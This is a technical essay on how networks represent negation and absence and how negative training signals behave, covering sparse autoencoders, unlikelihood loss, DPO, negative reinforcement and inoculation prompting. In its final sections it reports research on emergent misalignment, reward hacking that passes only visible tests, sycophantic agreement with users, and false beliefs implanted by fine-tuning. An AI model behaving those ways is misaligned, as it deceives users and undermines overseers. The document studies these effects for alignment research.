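When $n$ is 0, the output copies $b$, and when $n$ is 1, it reverses $b$. All the weights are negative, so only the biases can activate the units.

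Cybertronai's modern rerun produced a similar detector. In the run the page describes in detail, one hidden unit had an activation of about 0.9 whenever the negation bit and the first ordinary bit were both off.

Units of this type appeared in several of the 1986 experiments. In one, a network had to report whether an odd number of its four inputs were on. The number of hidden units that switched on equalled the number of inputs that were off. In another, a network learned to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares. Each hidden unit received input from a three-by-three patch of squares. In the most common solution, a unit was on unless part of the letter fell within its patch, so an active unit signalled an empty patch. The T, which is less compact, turned off 21 units and the C turned off 20, and the output depended on this difference.

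Rumelhart and colleagues found more negative weights than positive ones in all their simulations. Their explanation is that early in training on a hard problem, the random connections are as likely to hurt as to help, so the squared error is lowest if each output stays at 0.5. The network can keep the outputs there by turning off the hidden units that feed them, and one way to do that is to make the weights from the inputs negative. Some weights become positive later, but most stay negative. This explanation depends on the loss and output units they used, so it may not apply to a modern language model. But it does show that gradient descent can be biased toward units that respond to absence, the reverse of what the representation claim predicts.

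A network can also be designed to store what to avoid separately from what to seek. Ackley (1988), in *Associative Learning via Inhibitory Search*, described ALVIS, a system that learned from rewards and punishments. Its "do be" subnetwork recorded the locations where it had been rewarded, and its "don't be" subnetwork recorded those where it had been punished. To choose an action, ALVIS combined the outputs relevant to its current goal and compared them with its current location. It propagated the difference backward as an error through another network to find a movement toward the "do be" locations and away from the "don't be" ones. Ackley demonstrated ALVIS on a simulated robot that had to find a target.

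ALVIS represents a bad location in the same way as a good one, and applies a minus sign when it uses the record to choose a movement. It therefore doesn't need a unit that means "not at the bad location".

### Why absence features should be rare

Large networks can also put the minus sign in the readout. Suppose a network has a feature $x$ for X and a later unit would benefit from a "not X" feature, $1 - x$, with a weight of $w$. The contribution would be

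$$w(1 - x) = w - wx$$

The later unit can get the same contribution from $x$ itself, with a weight of $-w$ and a bias higher by $w$. A separate feature for "not X" would use space in the layer and give the later unit nothing new.

Such a feature would also be active almost all the time, because most things are absent from any given input. A photograph of a garden, for example, contains no helicopter or submarine. If X occurs in one input out of 1,000, a "not X" feature with a constant drive is active for the other 999. Learning that X is present gives about 10 bits of information, while learning that it is absent gives about 0.0014. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes the usual assumption that each token in a language model involves only a few concepts and that the coefficients of all the others are zero. A network with an active feature for every absent concept would not fit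 this assumption.

The 1986 networks had many absence detectors, which seems to make them a counterexample, but in the negation and parity problems each input bit was on in exactly half of the patterns. A bit's absence was therefore as informative as its presence, at one bit of information each. Concepts in photographs and text are rarely so evenly balanced.

The argument from the readout doesn't apply to combinations such as "c and not x". A weighted sum of $c$ and $x$ that is 1 for $c$ alone and 0 for $x$ alone is also 1 when both are present, but it should be 0. The network must instead pass a weighted sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and a unit that does this is an absence feature with a drive from $c$.

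Explicit absence features should therefore be most common where X is a serious possibility and its absence changes the answer. A network can recognise an Irish setter more easily if it can rule out the snout of a similar breed, but ruling out a helicopter doesn't help. Hesse and his co-authors report examples of the useful kind in image classifiers. A scarcity of general "no helicopter" features would not support the representation claim, because an efficient network would be unlikely to learn features of so little use even if it could represent them.

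### What sparse autoencoders can hide

To look for features in a language model, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the standard form:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

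Here $a$ is the list of activations and $\hat{a}$ is its reconstruction. $\sigma$ stands for ReLU or a similar function, not the S-shaped one used earlier. Each number in $f$ is the coefficient of one dictionary entry, or latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping most coefficients at zero.

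In the standard form the coefficients can't be negative, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but can't subtract it. If the activations differ from $b_{\text{dec}}$ by $-3d$, a latent with the direction $d$ can only have a coefficient of zero, as it would if the model's state were unrelated to $d$. Reconstructing the activations takes another latent, with the direction $-d$ and a coefficient of 3. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the dictionary then splits a single axis from male to female into two entries, or leaves out one of its ends.

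The pressure toward zero coefficients can hide an absence feature more thoroughly. Suppose a model has a feature for "not X" along a direction $d$, active on 999 inputs out of 1,000. Its contribution is $(1 - x)d$, which equals $d + x(-d)$, where $x$ is 1 when X is present and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder can reproduce this with the smallest sparsity penalty by putting $d$ into the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ and using a latent with the direction $-d$ that is active only when X is present, so a researcher who went through the dictionary would find an ordinary feature for X.

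Zhu and colleagues proposed a dictionary with signed coefficients. TopK, a common design, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Their version, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ coefficients furthest from zero, with their signs. Given the values 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 and $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. In tests on four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity. One latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in pairs of sentences that differed only in that word.

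They describe such latents as encoding a concept's "negation or semantic opposition", but negation and opposition are different. "Woman" is an opposite of "man", and a latent that is negative for "woman" and zero for a sentence about rain represents an axis with two ends. It doesn't represent "not a man", because that is equally true of the sentence about rain.

The later paper *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses signed coefficients but reports that AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK in a small language model (Pythia-160M) and an image model (DINOv2). Differences in training may explain the conflict with the original result.

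*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested another signed design on two language models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each latent is zero when its input falls within a range around zero, and can be positive or negative otherwise. The design reconstructed the activations almost as well as, or better than, a comparable non-negative dictionary with twice as many latents. Between 4% and 77% of the latents took both positive and negative values often enough to measure, depending on the model, the part of the model and the size of the dictionary.

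But judges who didn't know which method had produced these latents could rarely name an opposition between a latent's two ends. One latent, for example, had the phrase "Parent Revolution" at one end and words for media that Rupert Murdoch owned at the other. The judges also rarely found an opposition between latents in the non-negative dictionary that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Signed latents seem mostly to save space by storing two unrelated things on one axis, so a negative coefficient is weak evidence that a model represents "not X". The lack of a "not X" entry in a non-negative dictionary is also weak evidence that the model has no such representation.

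## Experiments that lower the probability of bad outputs

Developers often have an example of a bad answer, such as a faulty solution to an equation, but no right answer, so they can't train on it with ordinary cross-entropy. The simplest way to use the bad answer is to reverse the sign of the usual loss, so that training minimizes the answer's log-probability. Networks learn from such losses, but lowering the probability of one bad answer sometimes raises the probability of a worse one.

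### Where the freed probability goes

The network gives a photograph a logit of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". If we know only that "cat" is wrong, we can use $\log p_{\text{cat}}$ as the loss. Its derivative is $1 - p_{\text{cat}}$ for the "cat" logit and $-p_k$ for each of the others. A gradient step of size 1 changes the three logits to 1.665, 1.245 and 0.090. The table shows the resulting probabilities and those from a step that pushes down "rabbit" instead.

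| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| After pushing down "cat" | 0.537 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| After pushing down "rabbit" | 0.788 | 0.190 | 0.022 |

When we lower the probability of "cat", 84% of the probability it loses goes to "dog", even though nothing in the example indicated a dog. "Dog" gains the most because the network already gave it a higher probability than "rabbit".

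Training the network to make "rabbit" less probable also makes "dog" less probable, although we did not penalise "dog". The probability of "cat" rises by the total that the other two lose. If the photograph shows a dog, we were correct to penalise "rabbit", but doing so made the right answer less likely.

A short calculation explains the difference. The log-probability of an answer changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. For a small step that pushes down answer $n$, this means that another answer $j$ gains probability only if

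$$p_j > \sum_k p_k^2 - p_n$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the probabilities are. It is 1 if one answer has all the probability and close to 0 if thousands share it evenly. Here it is about 0.51. Pushing down "cat" gives a threshold below zero, so both other answers gain. Pushing down "rabbit" gives a threshold of 0.42, which only "cat" exceeds, so only "cat" gains.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that the most probable remaining answer always gains probability. They also found that the other answers lose more if the network was already confident or the penalised answer was already unlikely. Both trends follow from the inequality, because either condition raises the threshold. Language models are usually confident about most tokens after their first round of training,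 so the conditions for squeezing are common.

Researchers have used several losses that lower the probability of a specified answer. The three below change the logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change.

| Loss | Push on the penalised logit | "Cat" (0.665) | "Rabbit" (0.090) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | $1 - p$ | 0.335 | 0.910 |
| $p$ | $p(1 - p)$ | 0.223 | 0.082 |
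| $-\log(1 - p)$ | $p$ | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The loss $\log p$ pushes hardest on answers that are already unlikely, where squeezing does the most damage. The other two losses push less as the answer becomes less likely. The loss $\log p$ also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it indefinitely.

### Penalising a named word

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the loss $-\log(1 - p)$, called unlikelihood loss, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in text by people. They kept cross-entropy for the right token and added unlikelihood loss for every other token that had already appeared in the passage. In a second version, the model wrote its own continuations and they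 penalised the tokens in repeated phrases. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind reduced the repetition substantially. Human judges preferred the result to text from popular methods that change only how words are picked from the model's predictions.

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) applied the same loss to the word "not". BERT completed both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by" with "Apple". The researchers wrote grammar rules to negate Wikipedia sentences, then trained BERT on pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___", penalising it for predicting "soul". In other pairs the second sentence repeated the first, and an additional loss kept BERT's predictions close to the original ones.

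The model was tested on negated LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual statements to which other researchers had added "not" by hand. The error rate is the share of statements where the model's first choice is the word that the "not" rules out.

| Source of the facts | BERT | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| ConceptNet | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| Google-RE | 3.8% | 1.1% |
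| Mean | 9.0% | 4.0% |

Accuracy on the original, affirmative statements changed by at most half a percentage point. A control model trained with the additional loss but not the penalty had a mean error of 8.0%, so most of the improvement came from the negative signal.

The improvement depended on the sentence that came before the negated one. Without it, the mean error was 8.1%, no better than the control. A negated sentence on its own doesn't show that the missing word is wrong. "He did not advocate navigational improvements" may be true, and then a penalty on "improvements" teaches the model nothing about "not". The method also failed to carry over to a larger version of BERT. With the same learning rate and smaller batches, its mean error rose from 9.2% to 9.5%. A higher learning rate lowered it to 7.7%, but only by damaging accuracy on affirmative statements.

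This test is also lenient, because any word except the forbidden one counts as a success. After training, BERT completed "iOS is not developed by" with "Microsoft", which is sensible. But for "Charles Nodier did not die in", its first choice changed from "Paris" to "vain", followed by "error" and "doubt". The penalty had suppressed "Paris" without making other places the top predictions.

### Rewards below zero

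In reinforcement learning, a scorer gives each of the model's answers $y$ a reward $R$. The classic method, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction $R\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of giving that answer and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A positive reward makes the answer more probable, a negative reward makes it less probable, and a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

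It may seem that a network trained on rewards must learn something different from one trained on punishments. But adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the average update unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[(R + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] + c \sum_y \nabla \pi(y)$$

The probabilities $\pi(y)$ add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their derivatives add up to 0 and the last term disappears.

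Individual updates do change with the reward scheme. Suppose a model picks the better action, A, with probability 0.8 and the worse action, B, with probability 0.2. The table shows how far a step of size 1 moves the logit of A under four reward schemes. The logit of B moves equally far in the opposite direction.

| Rewards for A and B | After trying A | After trying B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
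| 1 and 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.16 |
| 11 and 10 | +2.20 | −8.00 | +0.16 |
| 0.8 and −0.2 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

Rewarding only A and punishing only B have the same average effect, although the punishments are rarer and larger. With rewards of 11 for A and 10 for B, training strongly reinforces B, the worse action, whenever the model tries it, so learning depends on updates cancelling out over many tries. If the rewards are instead 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, every try gives exactly the right update.

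For this reason, developers rarely use raw rewards. GRPO, a common method for training language models, subtracts from each answer's reward the average for a group of answers to the same question. PPO, an older method, subtracts an estimate of the expected reward. Answers that score below this baseline get a negative signal, so these methods routinely push models away from outputs even when no reward is negative.

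The equality holds on average, at one setting of the weights. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and each update changes the model that produces the next samples. Two reward schemes with the same average update can therefore lead to different final weights.

### Training on wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that was already good at mathematics, on 7,500 problems. Each copy made eight attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One copy learned only from its right attempts, another only from its wrong ones, and others from both, using PPO or GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder contest.

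| | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The model that learned only from its mistakes solved 75.7% of the MATH problems on the first attempt, almost as many as the models that learned from both kinds of attempt. The model that learned only from its successes also improved on first attempts, but its answers became so uniform that, when given four or more attempts, it did worse on MATH than before training. The AIME results are less certain because the contest has 30 problems, so a lead of 53.3% over 46.7% is a difference of two problems.

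A second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length in a "thinking" mode or answer without it. After training only on wrong attempts with the thinking mode off, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it achieves with thinking. Training only on right attempts did not improve it.

Zhu and colleagues define one objective as maximising the total probability of right answers and the other as minimising the total probability of wrong answers. These totals add up to 1, so the objectives differ only by a constant and their exact average gradients are identical. The difference in outcome must therefore come from the limited number of samples and from implementation details, such as dividing each answer's loss by its length.

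Sampling alone could explain the loss of variety. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions. If training reinforces right attempts, whichever solution the model happens to produce first becomes more probable, so the model produces it more often and training reinforces it again. If training only penalises wrong attempts, neither solution triggers an update. The measurements fit this explanation. The variety of the model's predictions dropped quickly when it was trained on right attempts but stayed near its original level when it was trained on wrong ones.

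Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to how a penalty redistributes probability. Penalizing a wrong token raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so probability shifts mainly to alternatives that were already likely. Squeezing is a smaller danger here than in the "rabbit" example, because the model generated the wrong attempts itself, and they mostly contain tokens to which it assigned high probability.

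This explanation also implies that if a model gives the right answer almost no probability, ruling out one wrong answer will mostly promote other wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which they chose for their strong mathematical knowledge, so the results may not hold for models that start out weaker. They report that performance declined noticeably when they trained only on wrong attempts for hundreds of steps. Adding the right attempts at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline and gave some of their best results. The decline may be specific to their loss, since Abdolmaleki and colleagues reported stable learning from negative feedback alone with a different one.

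### When the preferred answer loses probability too

Many developers train models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a widely used method for this. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-probabilities grows, whatever happens to each of them. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer goes from −10 to −15 and that of the rejected answer from −12 to −25. The gap has grown from 2 to 10, so the loss is lower, but the preferred answer is about 150 times less probable than it was.

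Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in experiments and call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then applied DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the probability of that word, averaged over ten prompts.

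| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred word | Opposed or doubtful words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two words were opposites, such as "Yes" preferred over "No", the preferred word also lost probability, but mostly to other spellings of itself. The harmful cases were pairs of words with similar meanings.

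This happens because of how a language model computes its logits. The model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, and each word's logit is the product of $h$ and that word's own vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To raise the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never", a gradient step moves $h$ in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If $h$ falls by 0.1, the logit of "Never" falls by 0.2 and that of "No" by 0.1, while that of "Yes" rises by 0.1. "No" has gained on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both, because the subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" share and leaves a direction that points toward "Yes". Razin and colleagues derived the general version for vectors of any size, including the case where the word vectors also change.

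The same effect made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests after training meant to make them refuse more. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each request in a set of unsafe requests, and preferred refusals to other answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a scoring model chose between them. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the whole set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training did not reward compliance or aim to make the models more helpful.

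These models wrote their own training answers, so sampling from the model is not enough to prevent the problem. Choosing the pairs carefully helps. Razin and colleagues scored how similar the two answers in each pair are in the model's internal vectors. In a test on a general preference dataset, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall. When they kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred answers also prevented the fall but raised refusals less.

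Ren and Sutherland studied how DPO's push against rejected answers affects a model. Developers often take both answers in a pair from people or from another model, so the model in training may give the rejected answer a very low probability. DPO still pushes that answer's log-probability down, and the push is close to its maximum when the answer is unlikely. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the preferred answer, the rejected answer and every variant that they tracked became less probable. The lost probability went to whatever was already most likely at each position, which is called the squeezing effect. This can make the model repeat the same phrases, the fault that Welleck and colleagues used a negative signal to correct.

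*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that handle both images and text, and traces it to "easy" rejected answers, ones the model would almost never have given. DPO has a factor that weakens the update once a pair is well separated, but according to this analysis the factor is often too weak. Easy negatives were merely useless for the SigLIP models of Zhai and colleagues, because the push from that loss shrinks as a wrong pairing becomes less probable, whereas the push from $\log p$ grows.

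Most remedies therefore reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to do this and reports much less squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* derives a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined what the negative half of such losses contributes over a whole training run in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They used the fully trained model's answers to represent the point that training had reached. At earlier stages of training, they calculated whether the negative part of the next update, taken alone, would make those answers more or less probable.

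When the model was trained only on bad examples, the negative updates moved it steadily toward its final answers. In DPO, on prompts like those in the training data, most of this movement came from the positive half, and the negative half had no clear direction. On prompts from another dataset, the negative half moved the model away from its final answers at first and toward them later, while the positive half moved it toward them first and then away. In PPO and GRPO, the negative updates offset the positive ones and did not move the model toward a stable endpoint, which Wang and colleagues interpret as leaving other answers possible.

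These findings weaken the reply that every push away from X is a pull toward everything else. The two descriptions are equivalent for a single gradient step. But over a training run that mixes both signals, the alternatives that a push favours change with the model, so the pushes don't add up to a fixed target. One limitation is that the method measures movement toward the model's answers at the end of training, whether or not those answers were good.

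### Whether rewards or prohibitions teach more

Writers disagree about whether positive or negative signals are inherently better teachers. *Positive Feedback is More Efficient Than Negative Feedback*, a 2025 blog post, argues geometrically for positive signals. Suppose we want to guide a simple creature to a spot with markers that either attract or repel it. One attracting marker on the spot is enough in any space. Repelling markers have to fence the creature in, which takes two on a line, three or four in a plane, and, by the post's estimate, between $2D$ and $2^D$ or more in $D$ dimensions. Behaviour has very many dimensions, so the post concludes that telling people what you want is far more efficient than telling them what you don't want.

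The exact numbers are doubtful. $D + 1$ markers can surround a point in $D$ dimensions, as the three corners of a triangle do in a plane, and whether the creature escapes between them depends on how they repel. The larger weakness is that the argument assumes a teacher who knows the right spot and a creature with no idea where to go. If most of the space is acceptable and we only want to keep the creature out of one hole, a single repelling marker there is enough.

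Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues for training with negative signals. Cheng holds that no list of preferences can be complete, because what makes one answer better than another depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want. An error such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", however, is wrong in every context, and anyone can check it without knowing the reader's tastes. Each prohibition rules out some possible answers, and later prohibitions never readmit them, so after enough prohibitions nearly every remaining answer is acceptable. Cheng adds that people who compare answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, which teaches models to flatter, and that a list of errors doesn't have this bias. The paper contains no new experiments and relies partly on the success of training only on wrong answers. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone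 may need positive signals.

Measuring information in bits helps to test both arguments. Learning that something is true gives $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the learner had assigned to it. Suppose a model considers 50,000 outputs equally likely. Learning which one is right gives 15.6 bits, while learning that a particular one is wrong gives about 0.00003 bits. Identifying the right output by exclusion alone would take 49,999 exclusions. The creature with no idea where to go is in this position, and the blog post is correct about it.

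Suppose the model gives 90% of its probability to one wrong output. Excluding that output provides 3.3 bits of information. If the right answer had 9%, identifying it would have provided 3.5 bits. A negative signal is therefore valuable when it rules out something the model would probably have produced. The wrong attempts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment met this condition, unlike the easy rejected answers in preference training.

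Cheng's argument also depends on this condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about $10^{47}$ ten-token answers are possible, and nobody could rule out the bad ones by listing them. Prohibitions work on a pretrained model because the positive targets of next-token prediction have already taught it to give almost all of those answers a negligible probability.

The claim that prohibitions only shrink the space is also false of neural networks, because all the prohibitions share the same weights. When Razin and colleagues' models learned to avoid certain refusals, they began to comply with requests they had previously refused. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Cheng presents as a model for training by prohibition, is a mixed case. A model criticises its answers according to written principles and rewrites them. Training first uses the rewritten answers as positive targets, then uses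 comparisons between answers.

Another argument for positive signals is that what they teach may last longer. A robot rewarded for collecting litter may learn to go where litter is, which brings more rewards and strengthens the habit. A robot that has learned not to knock over vases rarely gets into situations that would reinforce the lesson, so later training may gradually undo it. Zhu and colleagues describe the same property as an advantage, because the penalties stop once a model stops making a mistake, which keeps it from overfitting.

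Hosseini and colleagues came closest to testing this. They fine-tuned their negation-trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on RTE, a small dataset, it scored 74.5% on examples that contained negation, compared with 65.5% for ordinary BERT. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a large dataset, the scores were 60.9% and 60.6%. The researchers suspected that the longer training had erased what BERT had learned about "not", and applying the penalties again during that training didn't help. They didn't compare this with a positive lesson taught in the same way, so the result is consistent with prohibitions fading but can't show that they fade faster than anything else a network learns.

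## Experiments on what text with warnings and negations teaches

The penalties in those experiments came from the loss. People who write training text can also try to discourage something by putting a warning in front of it.

### What training does with a warning

Suppose a training document consists of the words "Do not use this code:" and a database query that an attacker could exploit. If $w$ is the warning and $c$ the code, the loss for the document is

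$$L = -\log p(w) - \log p(c \mid w)$$

where $p(c \mid w)$ is the probability of the code after the warning. Each term is a sum over tokens. After "Do not use this", the gradient step pushes up the logit of "code". After the colon, it pushes up the start of the unsafe query and pushes down the start of a safe one. The model becomes more likely to write warnings of this kind, and more likely to write unsafe code after one.

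The loss doesn't contain the probability of the code without the warning, but that probability can still change because the same weights produce both. A model with only two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, shows how. Let the logit for writing unsafe rather than safe code be

$$z = a + b\,m$$

where $m$ is 1 after a warning and 0 otherwise. We start with $a = -1.6$ and $b = 0$, so the model writes unsafe code 17% of the time in both cases. One gradient step of size 1 on the warned document raises $a$ and $b$ by 0.83 each. The rate of unsafe code rises to 52% after a warning and to 32% without one. The even split between $a$ and $b$ comes from the simplicity of the model, and a large network could divide the change differently.

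The result also depends on the rest of the training set. If each step also includes an example of safe code without a warning, which pushes $a$ down, the rate of unsafe code without a warning rises to about 33% in the first few steps, then falls and approaches zero with enough training. The loss on the warned document is therefore not enough to determine whether the training-text claim is true.

### Warnings in front of insecure code

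In a December 2025 preprint, Enkhbayar tested this by fine-tuning copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on different kinds of material about insecure code, mixed with clean code. Enkhbayar then prompted the models to write functions in which security flaws are common, such as database queries and login checks.

| Training material | Answers with insecure code | Answers with warning text |
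|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |
| Mentions in stories and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Prose descriptions of the flaws | 33.3% | 12% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Insecure code shown as correct | 83.3% | 0% |

The warnings clearly didn't stop the model from learning to write insecure code, but they may have affected how often it did so. All the rates for insecure code are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test prompts per condition. If so, the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two answers, and the results are compatible with warnings causing anything from a 27-percentage-point decrease to a 14-point increase. Prose descriptions appeared to double the rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, but that would be a difference of five answers, which chance could easily produce.

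The last column matters more for the training-text claim. Every answer from the model trained on warnings contained a warning, so the model had learned to write the warning along with the code. Training raised both $p(w)$ and $p(c \mid w)$, and together these could account for the 76.7% even if the model had become no more likely to write insecure code without a warning. The experiment can't show whether it had, because there were no answers without warnings. The study also counts insecure code as a failure whether or not it is marked "DO NOT USE", although the warning leaves a programmer better informed.

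Enkhbayar thinks the model completed a template without using the meaning of the warning. About a quarter of the answers support this, because they put the warning on code that wasn't insecure.

To explain the result, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder on another small model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature associated with code execution activated at 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model uses the same features to describe an act and to perform it, so when it learns one it also learns the other.

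But the model was writing insecure code in both conditions, and to do that, even a model that represented the warning's meaning perfectly would need features for the code. Comparing insecure code with a prose description of the same flaw would have been a better test of whether describing a flaw and writing it use overlapping features. Setting four related features to zero while the model wrote left the rate of insecure code at 88%, so the behaviour didn't depend on those features alone.

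### Markers that separate good text from bad

An older method, which *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) calls conditional training, uses labels on the training text to control what the model writes. Each piece of text gets a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, based on a scoring model's rating. The language model then learns from the marked text by ordinary next-token prediction.

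According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the pieces were single sentences or lines, and the tasks were to avoid toxic text, personal information and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. When the trained model writes, the program starts it off with the "good" marker and sets the probability of the "bad" marker to zero.

Korbak and colleagues compared five training objectives on these tasks. None of the others beat conditional training on both avoiding unwanted text and preserving general ability. Training with human preferences from the start worked much better than ordinary training followed by fine-tuning with feedback.

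Conditional training still raises the probability of toxic text after the "bad" marker, just as training on a warning raises the probability of the code after it. Unlike training on plain warnings, it also marks good text, so the model learns from labeled examples of both kinds. It also blocks the model from writing the "bad" marker. Without that block, the model could write the marker itself and continue with toxic text, much as Enkhbayar's model wrote its own warnings and continued with insecure code.

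A marker has less effect without the right contrast. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 invented documents per claim. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They put a tag before each invented document, left the tag out of the loss so that the model wouldn't learn to write it, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

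Even with the tag, the model generally treated plausible false claims as true. For example, it used the wrong baking temperature when writing a recipe page or software for an oven. The web pages were ordinary text, not chosen to contradict the claims, so they gave the model little reason to link the missing tag with the claim being false. Belief in the claims was also about the same whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. But an obscure source is a much weaker signal than an explicit denial, so this result doesn't show that the model would have ignored a denial.

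### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Anthropic's experiment with explicit requests for cheating used inoculation prompting, a method two groups published in 2025. The training prompts contain a request for the bad behaviour instead of a warning against it, and the test prompts omit the request.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

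In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The fine-tuned model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples had the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, a more worrying side effect in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes become hostile or deceptive on unrelated topics. Starting each training example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code when the researchers removed the instruction. A prompt that described the code's hidden errors also worked, but a placebo prompt with similar wording and no mention of errors did not, so the effect wasn't simply due to a change of prompt between training and testing.

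Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied four kinds of bad behaviour: code written to pass only the visible test, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and toxic replies. In the coding experiment, every training example passed only the visible test, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than before training. Unrelated instructions did much worse.

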